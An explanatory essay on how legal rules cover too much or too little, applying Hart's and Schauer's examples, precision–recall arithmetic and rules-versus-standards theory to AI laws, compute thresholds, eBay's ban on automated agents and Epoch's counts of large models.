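# Over-inclusive and under-inclusive AI restrictions and the legitimate tools they harm

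## What it means for a rule to cover too much or too little

Legislatures prohibit some uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and place duties on the companies that build the largest models, governments control exports of chips and software, and websites forbid automated visitors in their terms of use. Each of these restrictions needs a description of what it covers, and that description rarely matches the danger or nuisance that prompted the rule. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive when it leaves out harmful ones. The problem is much older than AI regulation, and legal philosophers usually explain it with an imaginary park.

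### The park rule

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids automobiles, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and around it a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where whoever applies the rule must make a decision that logic does not dictate. Later writers added other examples, and Schlag (1999), in *No Vehicles in the Park*, mentions an ambulance, a stroller and a wheelchair.

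Hart returned to the park in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), and this time gave the rule an aim, peace and quiet. The people who wrote it had decided that quiet was worth the loss of cars, buses and motorcycles. They had not thought of a child's electric toy car, so they had never decided whether the child's pleasure outweighs a little noise. Hart attributed this to two handicaps that all rule-makers share. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims stay partly unsettled. Fixing the meaning of "vehicle" once and for all gives certainty, but it forces officials to keep out things they would rather let in.

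In the park, noise is the target risk, the harm that the rule-makers want to prevent. The covered class is everything that counts as a vehicle. Being a vehicle is a proxy, an easily checked feature that stands in for the risk. The rule uses a proxy because a park keeper can recognise a vehicle at the gate but cannot know how loud it will be. The rule is over-inclusive if the covered class contains things that make no noise, and each of these is wrongly caught. It is under-inclusive if noisy things fall outside the class. A visitor with a loud radio is a missed case, because a radio is not a vehicle.

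A rule can have perfectly clear words and still fit badly. Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in the *Harvard Law Review*, asked whether a ban on vehicles in the park would cover a working military truck that a group of patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal there as a war memorial. He used the example to argue that nobody can tell what a rule covers without knowing its purpose. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks the example has force only because the truck really is a vehicle. A memorial bed of poppies would have raised no difficulty. Schauer prefers another of Fuller's cases, a rule against sleeping in a railway station. The rule is meant to stop homeless people from living there, but it also covers a tired passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train, because the passenger is clearly asleep.

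Sharper drafting therefore cures vagueness but may leave a rule just as over-inclusive. Vagueness also does its own harm, because people who cannot tell whether a rule applies to them often give up more than it requires. A cyclist, for example, might leave the bicycle at home to be safe. This is over-compliance, and the rule's collateral damage includes these losses as well as those of people the rule wrongly covers.

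Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, argues that a rule officials could ignore whenever it gave a silly result would be only a rule of thumb. A minimum driving age of sixteen is a proxy for responsible driving that fits some fifteen-year-olds and some adults badly, but it is a rule because officials follow it in those cases too. Schauer also notes that over-inclusion and under-inclusion are not equally easy to correct on the spot. Admitting a well-behaved guide dog to a restaurant despite a "No dogs allowed" sign seems to take less authority than extending the sign to keep out bears and pigs, though he adds that this depends on which official mistakes one fears more. If he is right, drafters have some reason to write broadly and trust officials to make exceptions, but that works only where someone is present to make them, and a filter that refuses all automated traffic has nobody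 in that position.

### Counting the two errors

Suppose the park keeper logs 100 things that visitors bring to the gate in a week. Twenty of them are noisy. The rule covers 25 things, 15 of which are noisy.

| | Noisy (carries the target risk) | Quiet (does not) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the covered class | 15 rightly caught | 10 wrongly caught | 25 |
| Outside the covered class | 5 missed | 70 rightly left alone | 75 |
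| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of caught cases that are risky, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of risky cases that the rule catches, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Over-inclusion lowers precision and under-inclusion lowers recall.

Rewording the rule to cover less of what it shouldn't tends to make it miss more of what it should, and vice versa. If the council forbids anything with wheels, the rule might catch 19 of the noisy things along with 31 quiet ones, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 38%. If it forbids only vehicles with a running engine, it might catch 11 noisy things and one quiet one, raising precision to 92% but lowering recall to 55%. A better proxy, such as a sound meter reading, could improve both but would be harder to check.

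Precision also depends on how common the risk is, which is easy to overlook. Let *p* be the share of all cases that carry the risk, *r* the recall, and *f* the share of harmless cases that the rule catches by mistake. Then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the park *p* is 0.2, *r* is 0.75 and *f* is 10 out of 80, or 0.125, which gives the 60% found above. If only one thing in a hundred were noisy, and the rule were just as good at telling noisy things from quiet ones, precision would fall to about 6%, so about 94 of every 100 things caught would be harmless. Rules against rare disasters have this problem however carefully people draft them. Whether 94 wrongly caught cases are acceptable also depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which neither ratio measures.

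### How AI rules describe their class

Drafters of AI rules have used several kinds of proxy. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) sorts the sources of AI risk into how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. Existing rules also depend on the amount of computing used to train a model, who develops or uses it, and how a tool accesses a website.

The European Union's AI Act comes close to a rule by technique in how it sets its outer scope. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on that definition. According to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), they exclude linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, but include expert systems, which apply knowledge that specialists have written down.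 A public agency can do a good deal of damage with a simple scoring formula. Soizic Pénicaud and the group IA Ciudadana warned in 2025 that if the definition excludes rule-based automation, programs that score people or decide who is eligible for a benefit would be left out of the EU's database of risky systems. The Commission concedes that no exhaustive list of what is in or out is possible.

Other parts of the EU AI Act restrict systems by how they are used. The Act generally prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace (*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, 2026), whatever technique they use. This targets the harm much more closely, but the workplace ban doesn't cover the same software when a shop uses it on customers.

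The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, by their capabilities. A model carries "systemic risk" if evaluators establish, using benchmarks and other technical tools, that it has high-impact capabilities. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes them in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, includes a compute threshold in its definition of the "frontier models" it covers. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists the conditions, one of which is that training used more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning.

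A rule's precision and recall depend on both the class of systems it covers and the risk it targets, so a compute threshold can do tolerably against one risk and badly against another. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) accepts compute as a rough proxy for some catastrophic and security risks, but argues that it fails to capture how unfair treatment arises, which depends on where and on whom people use a system.

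SB 53 also sets rules by developer. Its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenues above $500 million according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. Revenue has no direct connection with what a model can do. The bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then call for another law. So some under-inclusion is deliberate. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) accepts this if legislators say so openly. It criticizes the EU's AI Act for not distinguishing the models that can cause systemic risk from the smaller set that lawmakers chose to regulate. As a result, a former frontier model can lose its systemic-risk label when newer models arrive, even though its risks and uses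 have not changed.

The last kind of description concerns how a tool reaches a website. The online marketplace eBay forbids users from accessing its services by "any robot, spider, scraper" or other automated means without permission. The rule applies regardless of what the tool can do, who built it or what it is for.

Most jurisdictions still rely on words to define which AI models a rule covers, although numerical thresholds and designations get most of the attention. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Seventeen of the twenty have at least one definition of general-purpose AI or something similar. In fifteen of those, a model is in scope if it matches a written description, produces a named kind of content, or both. Only the EU and South Korea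 add a capability trigger and a power to designate particular models. In most of these jurisdictions, then, a developer who wants to know whether a rule applies has to interpret its wording, as in Hart's question about what counts as a "vehicle".

### Schuett's case against the word "AI"

If words do most of the work, it matters which words. Schuett sets out six requirements for a legal definition, which he derives from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. A definition must not be over-inclusive, because the principle of proportionality forbids the EU to do more than its objectives need. It must not be under-inclusive, or the rule will not be effective. It must be precise and it must be understandable; both follow from legal certainty in Europe and from the American doctrine that a law is void if people have to guess at its meaning. Finally it should be practicable, so that people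 can apply it with the information they normally have, and flexible enough to survive technical change. (Schuett's "precision" means a clear boundary and has nothing to do with the ratio above.)

He then marks the term "AI", and the three narrower kinds of description, against this list.

| Does the description meet the requirement? | "AI" | Technique | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
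| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Clear boundary | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Definitions of AI reach game-playing programs that need no regulation. Some also miss dangerous systems. If AI means a machine that achieves its goals, a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians does not count as AI. Many definitions also compare AI with human intelligence, which nobody has managed to define either. Schuett concludes that policy makers should not use the term "AI" to set the scope of a rule, and should instead start from the risk they want to reduce and describe its causes.

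In response to the objection that courts already cope with imprecise legal terms, Schuett argues that some terms are vaguer than others, that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that leaving its meaning to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. Schuett also addresses the objection that the EU's 2021 draft did define AI, calling that definition an "empty shell" because the draft's scope depended on its lists of techniques and high-risk applications. The final Act no longer has the list of techniques and relies on the inference test, so the definition now does more to determine what the law covers than it did in the draft.

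The marks in the table are Schuett's judgments, as he says, and some are open to dispute. He marks application as not over-inclusive, yet marks it down in the next row because systems used in the same context do not all pose the same risk, which seems a reason to expect over-inclusion too. His mark for the flexibility of "AI" is also doubtful. It rests on the age of some definitions, but the legislative handbook *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) reports that after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, drafters pushed to amend capability-based definitions to cover generative models. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definition many laws borrow, also revised its text. The proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act needed no such change, because it refers to automated systems that make important decisions.

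Schuett's remedy is to combine elements, for example facial recognition, used for law enforcement, based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). This reduces over-inclusion but cannot reduce under-inclusion. Each condition added with "and" either shrinks the covered class or leaves it unchanged, so recall can only stay the same or fall. A police force whose face-matching software learned without labels would fall outside his example, however many people the software misidentified.

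Nicholas Garcia, in the closing chapter of the same handbook, goes further and suggests that legislators should sometimes not define AI at all. Discrimination, unsafe products and deceptive practices are older than AI, and a law can forbid them directly. Of the 20 binding instruments that Schwab and colleagues found, 15 already impose obligations relevant to general-purpose AI without defining it, though not necessarily for this reason. They regard this as a mismatch, since the careful definitions are in non-binding guidance. Garcia's argument suggests that leaving out the definition is reasonable in some cases. For example, a Brazilian election rule on synthetic campaign material applies to whoever distributes it, so it doesn't need to define the model that made it. But Schwab and colleagues stress that rules about conduct mostly take effect only after somebody has done something wrong.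 That may be acceptable for a fake campaign video, but it is much less acceptable for a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon.

### Two families of restriction

The EU and California rules restrict AI systems, or the people who build and use them. The eBay clause is one of a second group of rules, which restrict automated tools of every sort but are adopted or tightened because of AI. The earlier version already banned robots, spiders, scrapers and "other automated means". The new version, which took effect in February 2026, adds a parenthesis after those words that names buy-for-me agents, bots that run on large language models, and any process that tries to place orders without human review. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* prints the two versions together. Because the parenthesis begins "including, without limitation", it only adds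 examples to a class that already included everything automatic. Both versions therefore cover an ordinary price-checking script as well as an AI shopping agent.

By early December 2025 eBay had also added similar language to its robots.txt, the file that states which crawlers (programs that automatically visit and copy pages) may visit a website. The file does not block crawlers by itself; Modern Retail's *The Marketplace Boom* (2025) calls such instructions advisory. According to the trade publication CX Network, eBay turned away all automated agents from its shopping-cart pages except Google's shopping bot. This suggests that eBay does not object to automation as such.

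The company said it wanted to keep interactions predictable and safe for buyers and sellers, apply usage limits and keep the service reliable. Some of these reasons concern consumer protection, and others concern the load on eBay's servers. Many restrictions in this second family protect revenue, copyright or servers rather than safety. A newspaper that blocks crawlers so that AI companies cannot copy its articles is defending its copyright and income, and a small site that blocks them because bots overload it is defending its server. Both aims are legitimate, but they target different risks, so a visitor that matters to one site may not matter to the other. For example, a library's crawler that saves one copy of each page for an archive adds to the load on the small site's server, but a newspaper worried only about AI training may have no reason to block it.

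## Theories of how precise a rule should be

Legislators who want to limit a risk can settle the details in advance, or they can forbid something general, such as "unreasonable risk", and let a court decide afterwards what that covers. Lawyers often call the first kind of law a rule and the second a standard. A law that requires a report from anyone who trains a model with more than a stated number of operations is a rule in this narrow sense, while a duty to take reasonable care before releasing a model is a standard. Since the 1970s, scholars have asked which of the two serves society better and how detailed a rule should be.

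### Rules and standards

Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) treats the choice between precise and general wording largely as a matter of minimizing costs, including the costs of writing and applying the law. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) separates two questions that people tend to confuse: when a law's content is decided and how detailed that content is. A rule's content is decided before anyone acts and a standard's only afterwards, but either can be simple or complex. A court can apply a duty of reasonable care by asking one crude question, and a rule can run to pages of tables. People who complain that rules are over-inclusive and standards are not are therefore often comparing a simple rule with a complex standard. A compute threshold fits its purpose badly because it relies on a single number, and it would fit just as badly if a judge adopted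 the same number after the event.

Eric Posner (1997), in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, sets out Kaplow's model step by step. In the simplest case, nobody looks up the law before acting, so people take the same precautions and cause the same number of accidents under a rule as under a standard. The legislature then needs only to compare the one-time cost of drawing up a rule with the cost of judging an accident multiplied by the number of accidents it expects. Suppose that working out which AI models need a safety test costs $10 million and that each lawsuit under a general duty of care costs $500,000. The rule is cheaper if the legislature expects more than 20 lawsuits.

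The comparison between rules and standards changes if people take legal advice before they act. If they would take advice under either a rule or a standard, the standard leads to higher legal fees, as well as higher costs in the lawsuits that still occur. If they would take advice about a rule but not about a standard, which is plausible because advice about a rule is cheaper, the rule also has the advantage that people who know what it requires take better precautions.

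The choice between a rule and case-by-case judgment therefore depends a good deal on how often a question comes up. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a court or regulator could examine each one closely. A busy website may receive automated visits every second, and nobody can hold a hearing about each visit, so a rule has to govern them.

Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) is more about power than efficiency. A police officer who must ticket everyone driving above 55 miles per hour decides only how fast a car was going. An officer told to "ensure safe driving" also decides what safe driving is. Schauer places these instructions on a continuum, where a rule's position depends on how large its categories are and how far officials may look past them to its purpose. On this account, the drawback of a rule is that officials sometimes have to follow it to a result they can see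 is wrong, but whoever wrote it keeps control of the decision. Schauer puts little weight on certainty and predictability, the more familiar arguments for rules, because he thinks their supporters often overstate them.

This helps explain why someone might knowingly prefer a badly fitting rule. A fixed compute threshold leaves the decision with the legislature, whereas a power to designate particular models, which the EU also has, gives part of it to officials. A developer who fears arbitrary treatment, or a citizen who fears that officials will go easy on large companies, may think the threshold's mistakes are worth accepting.

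### Diver's rule for retiring pilots

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver distinguishes three things people mean when they ask for a precise rule. They may want it to be transparent, so that its words have well-defined and widely accepted meanings; accessible, so that people can apply it to a real situation without excessive effort; or congruent, so that it produces the behaviour the rule-maker wanted. Over-inclusion and under-inclusion are both failures of congruence.

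Diver's example is a US aviation rule of 1959 that barred anyone from piloting a commercial airliner after their sixtieth birthday. He supposes that the aim is for pilots to retire when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. He compares the age limit with two other wordings. One bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident" from flying. The other uses tables to disqualify pilots by combinations of age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

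The age limit of 60 is easy to understand, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let some fly who should stop. The "unreasonable risk" wording seems close to the rule's aim, but different people will interpret it differently. The tables are objective and may separate safe pilots from unsafe ones quite well, but they are hard to use. Combining the versions doesn't solve the problem, because if the agency exempts especially robust sixty-year-olds, it has to define "robust." "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while an ability to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but a poor guide to who can fly safely. Congress raised the age to 65 in 2007, nearly half a century after the agency chose 60.

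AI rules come in much the same three forms. A threshold of 10^26 operations is like the sixtieth-birthday rule, a duty to avoid unreasonable risk is like the second wording, and a long list of capability tests is like the medical tables.

Diver, loosely following Ehrlich and Posner, sorts the costs of any wording into four groups. The first concerns compliance. Clear wording makes people more likely to obey and evasion less likely to succeed, until the rule becomes so long that people cannot find the clause that applies to them. The second is misclassification, which includes over- and under-inclusion. Officials also misclassify cases when they misread vague rules, so sharper wording may only replace their mistakes with the drafter's. The third is the cost of making the rule, since somebody has to gather information and the rule-makers have to agree. Precise wording exposes disagreements,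 so Diver expects large legislatures to favour vague language. The fourth is the cost of applying the rule, which falls on officials and the public.

Which of these matters most depends on the subject. Diver expects highly transparent rules for harmful conduct that people can easily hide, such as unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, because compliance is especially important there. Tax and workplace-safety agencies rely on large, scattered staffs, so the cost of applying their rules also favours transparency. Where misclassification has serious consequences, he expects flexible or intricate rules. He also says agencies tend to grant licences under looser criteria because they must predict future conduct in a small number of large, complicated cases.

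For advanced AI, the framework supports a clear threshold because companies can train models in private, but it also supports a careful assessment of each model because a mistake in either direction could do serious harm. Such an assessment is only worthwhile if someone has the information and skill to carry it out.

### When a broad rule is worth its mistakes

Much of the case for broad restrictions rests on the fact that some harms are irreversible. If a regulator wrongly restricts a harmless system, it can lift the restriction later and perhaps compensate the owner. If it overlooks a system that helps somebody start an epidemic, it cannot undo the result, and so it cannot learn from its mistakes in the usual way. A broad and simple class is also easier to police, because an inspector checks one number or one fact instead of reconstructing a company's risk assessment. It should be harder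 to evade too, since a developer generally has to change more about a system to escape a large class than a small one.

The burden of securing these advantages falls mostly on people who pose no danger. Exemptions are the obvious remedy, but Diver warns that handling waiver requests can use up many of the resources that a vague standard would have needed. Applicants also face legal fees. If these come to $20,000, a company that stands to lose $1 million will apply, but a volunteer project that stands to lose $5,000 will not. Over-compliance causes further losses, even among people the rule never covered. Dickinson (2026) adds in *Law Proofing the Future* that large incumbents tend to shape rules written for a particular technology, and that agencies find such rules hard to update.

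The harm from blocking a legitimate tool cannot always be undone. If a rule stops an archive from copying a web page and the owner then deletes the page, the archive cannot copy it even after the rule is lifted.

A hypothetical example shows the trade-off. Suppose 1,000 AI systems are in use and 20 are dangerous. A broad rule that catches 300 systems, including 19 of the dangerous ones, has a recall of 95% and a precision of about 6%. A narrow rule that catches 40 systems, including 12 of the dangerous ones, has a recall of 60% and a precision of 30%.

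To choose between them, a legislator needs to weigh the two kinds of mistake against each other. Let a wrong catch cost *w* and a miss cost *m*. The broad rule wrongly catches 281 systems and misses one, for a total cost of 281*w* + *m*. The narrow rule wrongly catches 28 and misses eight, for a total of 28*w* + 8*m*. Moving from the narrow rule to the broad one therefore adds 253 wrong catches and prevents seven misses, and it is worthwhile only if

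7*m* > 253*w*, that is, if *m* is more than about 36 times *w*.

The break-even ratio moves when people respond to the rules:

| | Broad rule: wrongly caught / missed | Narrow rule: wrongly caught / missed | Broad rule is better if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone simply obeys | 281 / 1 | 28 / 8 | 36 wrong catches |
| Over-compliance doubles the wrong catches | 562 / 1 | 56 / 8 | 72 wrong catches |
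| Nine of the 19 evade the broad rule, nobody evades the narrow one | 281 / 10 | 28 / 8 | never better |
| The same share evades each rule | 281 / 10 | 28 / 13.7 | 69 wrong catches |

A dangerous system may never do any harm, so *m* is the cost of the harm multiplied by the chance that it happens. Even if the harm would be a catastrophe, *m* can therefore be less than the cost of 36 wrong catches. If a wrong catch costs $50,000, the break-even value of *m* is about $1.8 million. If the catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the broad rule is then better when a missed system has more than about a 1 in 5,500 chance of causing it. The broad rule is much better at 1 in 1,000 but worse at 1 in 10,000. Well-informed people could disagree by a factor of ten about a probability like that, so they could agree that the harm would be terrible and still disagree about which rule is better.

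The third row of the table depends on the strong assumption that developers of dangerous systems redesign them to avoid the broad rule but not the narrow one. If the same share *e* of dangerous systems evades both rules, the broad rule still has fewer misses, but its advantage shrinks and the break-even ratio rises to 36/(1 − *e*).

Even a broad rule can be easy to evade if people can easily change the feature it uses. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) gives an example from agriculture. Legislation meant to address public worries about health risks covered crops altered with recombinant DNA technology. Plant breeding then shifted toward mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. This also produced genetically modified crops with commercially desirable traits, but the legislation did not cover them. The paper concludes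 that regulators should generally choose their targets by what AI systems do and the consequences, rather than by how engineers build them.

### Regulating verbs instead of nouns

Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubt that there is any right definition of a robot or of AI, and they expect even thoughtful definitions to become overbroad, under-inclusive or irrelevant before long. They say California defined a social media "bot" so broadly that carrying a smartphone might make a person one. Federal motor vehicle safety standards, in contrast, presumed that only humans drive, so they could exclude self-driving cars even if those became the best drivers on the road.

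Casey and Lemley first recommend regulating behaviour wherever possible, or "regulate verbs, not nouns". The Brazilian election rule on synthetic campaign material is an example. Where the law has to tell robots from other things, they want case-by-case decisions based on six functional criteria, which they think courts are generally better placed than legislators to apply. They call this Turing's Razor, after the computer scientist Alan Turing. If a definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and to keep it short-term. They therefore prefer standards to rules, and would accept higher costs of applying the law to avoid being tied to a bad definition.

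A rule about conduct can still be over-inclusive. Fuller's rule against sleeping in the railway station bans an act, but it still applies to the tired passenger. The eBay clause against automated access is also a rule about conduct, and that doesn't make it any narrower. Casey and Lemley's advice removes the need to decide what kind of machine something is, but a drafter still has to describe the conduct accurately.

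Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives reasons to think that rules about use are not enough. He does not oppose them, though he argues that they can easily become onerous. His main concern is that only the developer can take primary responsibility for some precautions, such as checking training data for security vulnerabilities, researching how to control a model, or giving it to the government for testing before release. A law against misuse does not directly require any of these. The same difficulty applies to Dickinson's proposal to leave most new harms to existing tort, contract and criminal law as judges adapt it.

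A defender of Casey and Lemley could reply that releasing an untested model is also conduct, and a legislature could forbid it. That seems right, but the law would have to define which models need testing, so that the duty doesn't cover every spreadsheet macro. Rules that require precautions in advance, which matter most when the harm is irreversible, therefore still need a definition of the technology they cover.

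Ball would regulate the frontier company, including all its models, research practices and internal processes, rather than individual models. Developers update models almost weekly, and thresholds designed before reasoning models, which get much of their ability from additional training after the main run, would have missed systems that were plainly at the frontier. As the frontier moves, a fixed threshold also takes in smaller companies that may be unable to comply. A company is more stable than a model, but someone still has to decide which companies are at the frontier, and any easily checked feature they use, such as revenue, will also be a proxy.

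### How courts ask the question

American courts deal with vagueness and over-inclusion under separate doctrines. The void-for-vagueness doctrine lets a court strike down a law, usually one that carries a penalty, if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids. Diver connects the doctrine with transparency. In Grayned v. City of Rockford (1972), the US Supreme Court gave several reasons for it: people deserve fair warning, officials should not be free to enforce a law arbitrarily, and citizens who are unsure of a boundary over-comply by keeping further away from it than they need to.

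The vagueness doctrine gives little help to someone whom a clear rule wrongly catches. An absurdly low compute threshold would not be vague, because any developer who kept records could tell whether a model exceeded it.

The overbreadth doctrine addresses over-inclusion directly, but mainly in laws that restrict speech. It lets a person whose own speech the government may lawfully punish challenge a law because it also restricts too much protected speech by others. Diver gives an economic explanation, which is that speech is often worth more to society than to the speaker, so losing it is an especially harmful mistake. In United States v. Hansen (2023) the Supreme Court said that the unconstitutional applications must be realistic and "substantially disproportionate to the statute's lawful sweep". This is close to a test of precision, but the court counts only unconstitutional applications,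 and a law may burden many harmless people without violating anyone's constitutional rights.

In the EU, the principle of proportionality applies to all legislation. A measure must be suitable for its aim, legislators must choose the least onerous of the suitable options, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. How strictly judges apply these tests depends on what is at stake. In the 1990 Fedesa case, the animal-medicine industry argued that a European ban on certain hormones in livestock went further than necessary. The Court of Justice upheld the ban, saying that where legislators have wide discretion, it would strike down only "manifestly inappropriate" measures.

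The court was much stricter in Digital Rights Ireland (2014), which concerned a directive that made telecom companies keep records of their customers' communications for police use. It struck the directive down, and one of its main objections was that the records covered practically everyone, including people with no suspected link to serious crime. The over-inclusion was so broad that the judges did not need to calculate a ratio.

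### Where the numbers come from

Eric Posner points out that to use even Kaplow's simple model, a legislature must know the cost of drawing up a rule and of enforcing a standard, the price of legal advice, the chance of an accident when people know the law and when they do not, and the harm an accident would do. He argues that if the legislature pays for studies thorough enough to supply these numbers, it will also have learned enough to write a good rule, and standards would never be worth having. If it orders only a limited study, it must first decide whether that study is worth its cost, which raises the same kind of question again, without end.

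Posner does not think this refutes the economic approach, because a model can show people what to consider even when they cannot measure it. But he doubts that it describes what lawmakers do. In his account, legislatures and courts mostly imitate earlier laws, including foreign ones. National AI laws that borrow the OECD's definition of AI fit that account.

For the break-even calculation, a legislator only has to judge whether a miss is worse than 36 wrong catches, not put an exact value on it. But the figure of 36 depends on how many systems each wording covers and how many of them are dangerous, which cannot be worked out from theory. The number of dangerous systems is especially hard to find when the harm has not yet happened. Legislators also cannot predict from theory how many developers will redesign their systems, or how many harmless users will give up out of caution.

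Diver suggested testing a draft rule on people, an early version of what would now be called a test set. A researcher would give hypothetical cases to a random sample of the rule's audience. The researcher would measure congruence by how often their answers matched the ones the rule-maker intended, transparency by how often they agreed with one another, and accessibility by how long they took. He thought the results would be expensive to obtain and still only proxies. Counting the models above a compute threshold is cheaper, because it requires only a list of models and an estimate of the computing used to train each one.

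## Counts of the models that compute thresholds cover

### How to estimate training compute

To count the models above a compute threshold, a researcher must know how many FLOP went into training each one. Developers seldom publish the total, so Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, usually has to work it out from other facts.

The simplest way to estimate training compute is from the model's size and the amount of text it trained on. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a piece of a word) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Epoch's estimate. If the developer has disclosed its hardware instead, the total is the number of chips times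 the speed each sustains times the length of the run. For example, 30,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a little over three months.

For many commercial models neither set of facts is public. Epoch then infers the compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models for which it knows both. When it tried this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the benchmark method put it at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The method also put one of the Llama 3 models above the threshold when its actual total was below it.

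A developer doesn't have this difficulty, because it can add up its own records. It can also calculate its compute before training, because it has to decide in advance how many chips to use and for how long. Lawmakers use compute as a proxy mainly because it can be calculated this early, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that most developers will know which side of a threshold they are on, because models tend to differ in compute by factors of ten. They also think training compute is harder to game than most proxies.

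### The thresholds now in force or proposed

The lowest threshold in use comes from guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, which Lenhart, Adams and colleagues reproduce. A model probably counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission says this amount is typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. The criterion is only indicative. Models that transcribe speech, sharpen images or compose music don't count as general-purpose even if they exceed 10^23 FLOP, and a model below the threshold can count in exceptional cases.

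Developers of general-purpose models must meet basic duties, such as providing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. The EU presumes that models above its second threshold, 10^25 FLOP, pose systemic risk, and their developers have heavier duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

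The American threshold of 10^26 comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report to the government on models above it. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, presumably because the drafters feared that a small specialised model could help somebody design a pathogen. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Later American laws have kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the biological one.

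| Law or bill | Compute line | Money test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | more than 10^23, with language, image or video output | none | in use since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | more than 10^25, rebuttable | none | in use since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 | heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | in force since January 2026 |
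| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | as in California | as in California | take effect at the start of 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | more than 10^26 | no coverage unless revenue exceeds $50 million | House draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | more than 10^26 | heavier duties by revenue and AI spending together | not law; since revised |

The three state laws originally differed. According to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado's 2026 commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, New York's law at first added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from the outputs of a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording.

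SB 53's revenue threshold for a large developer was also raised from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Unlike the state laws, the Great American AI Act draft puts a $50 million revenue test in its basic definition of a frontier developer, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but had no revenue could therefore train the largest model in the world and have no obligations under the draft.

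The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, closes part of that gap. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations, or starts to, whatever their revenue. A "large" frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The spending condition excludes a profitable retailer that trains one model as a sideline, which California's revenue test might class as large. But because a developer has to meet both conditions, the laboratory with no sales still avoids the heavier duties however much it spends.

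### Epoch's counts and its forecast

Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, the EU's lower threshold, in April 2024, and another 86 that might be above it. By May 2025 Epoch had counted at least 324. Some of the increase may come from better searching, but even if all 86 uncertain models are included in the first count, the count nearly doubled in 13 months.

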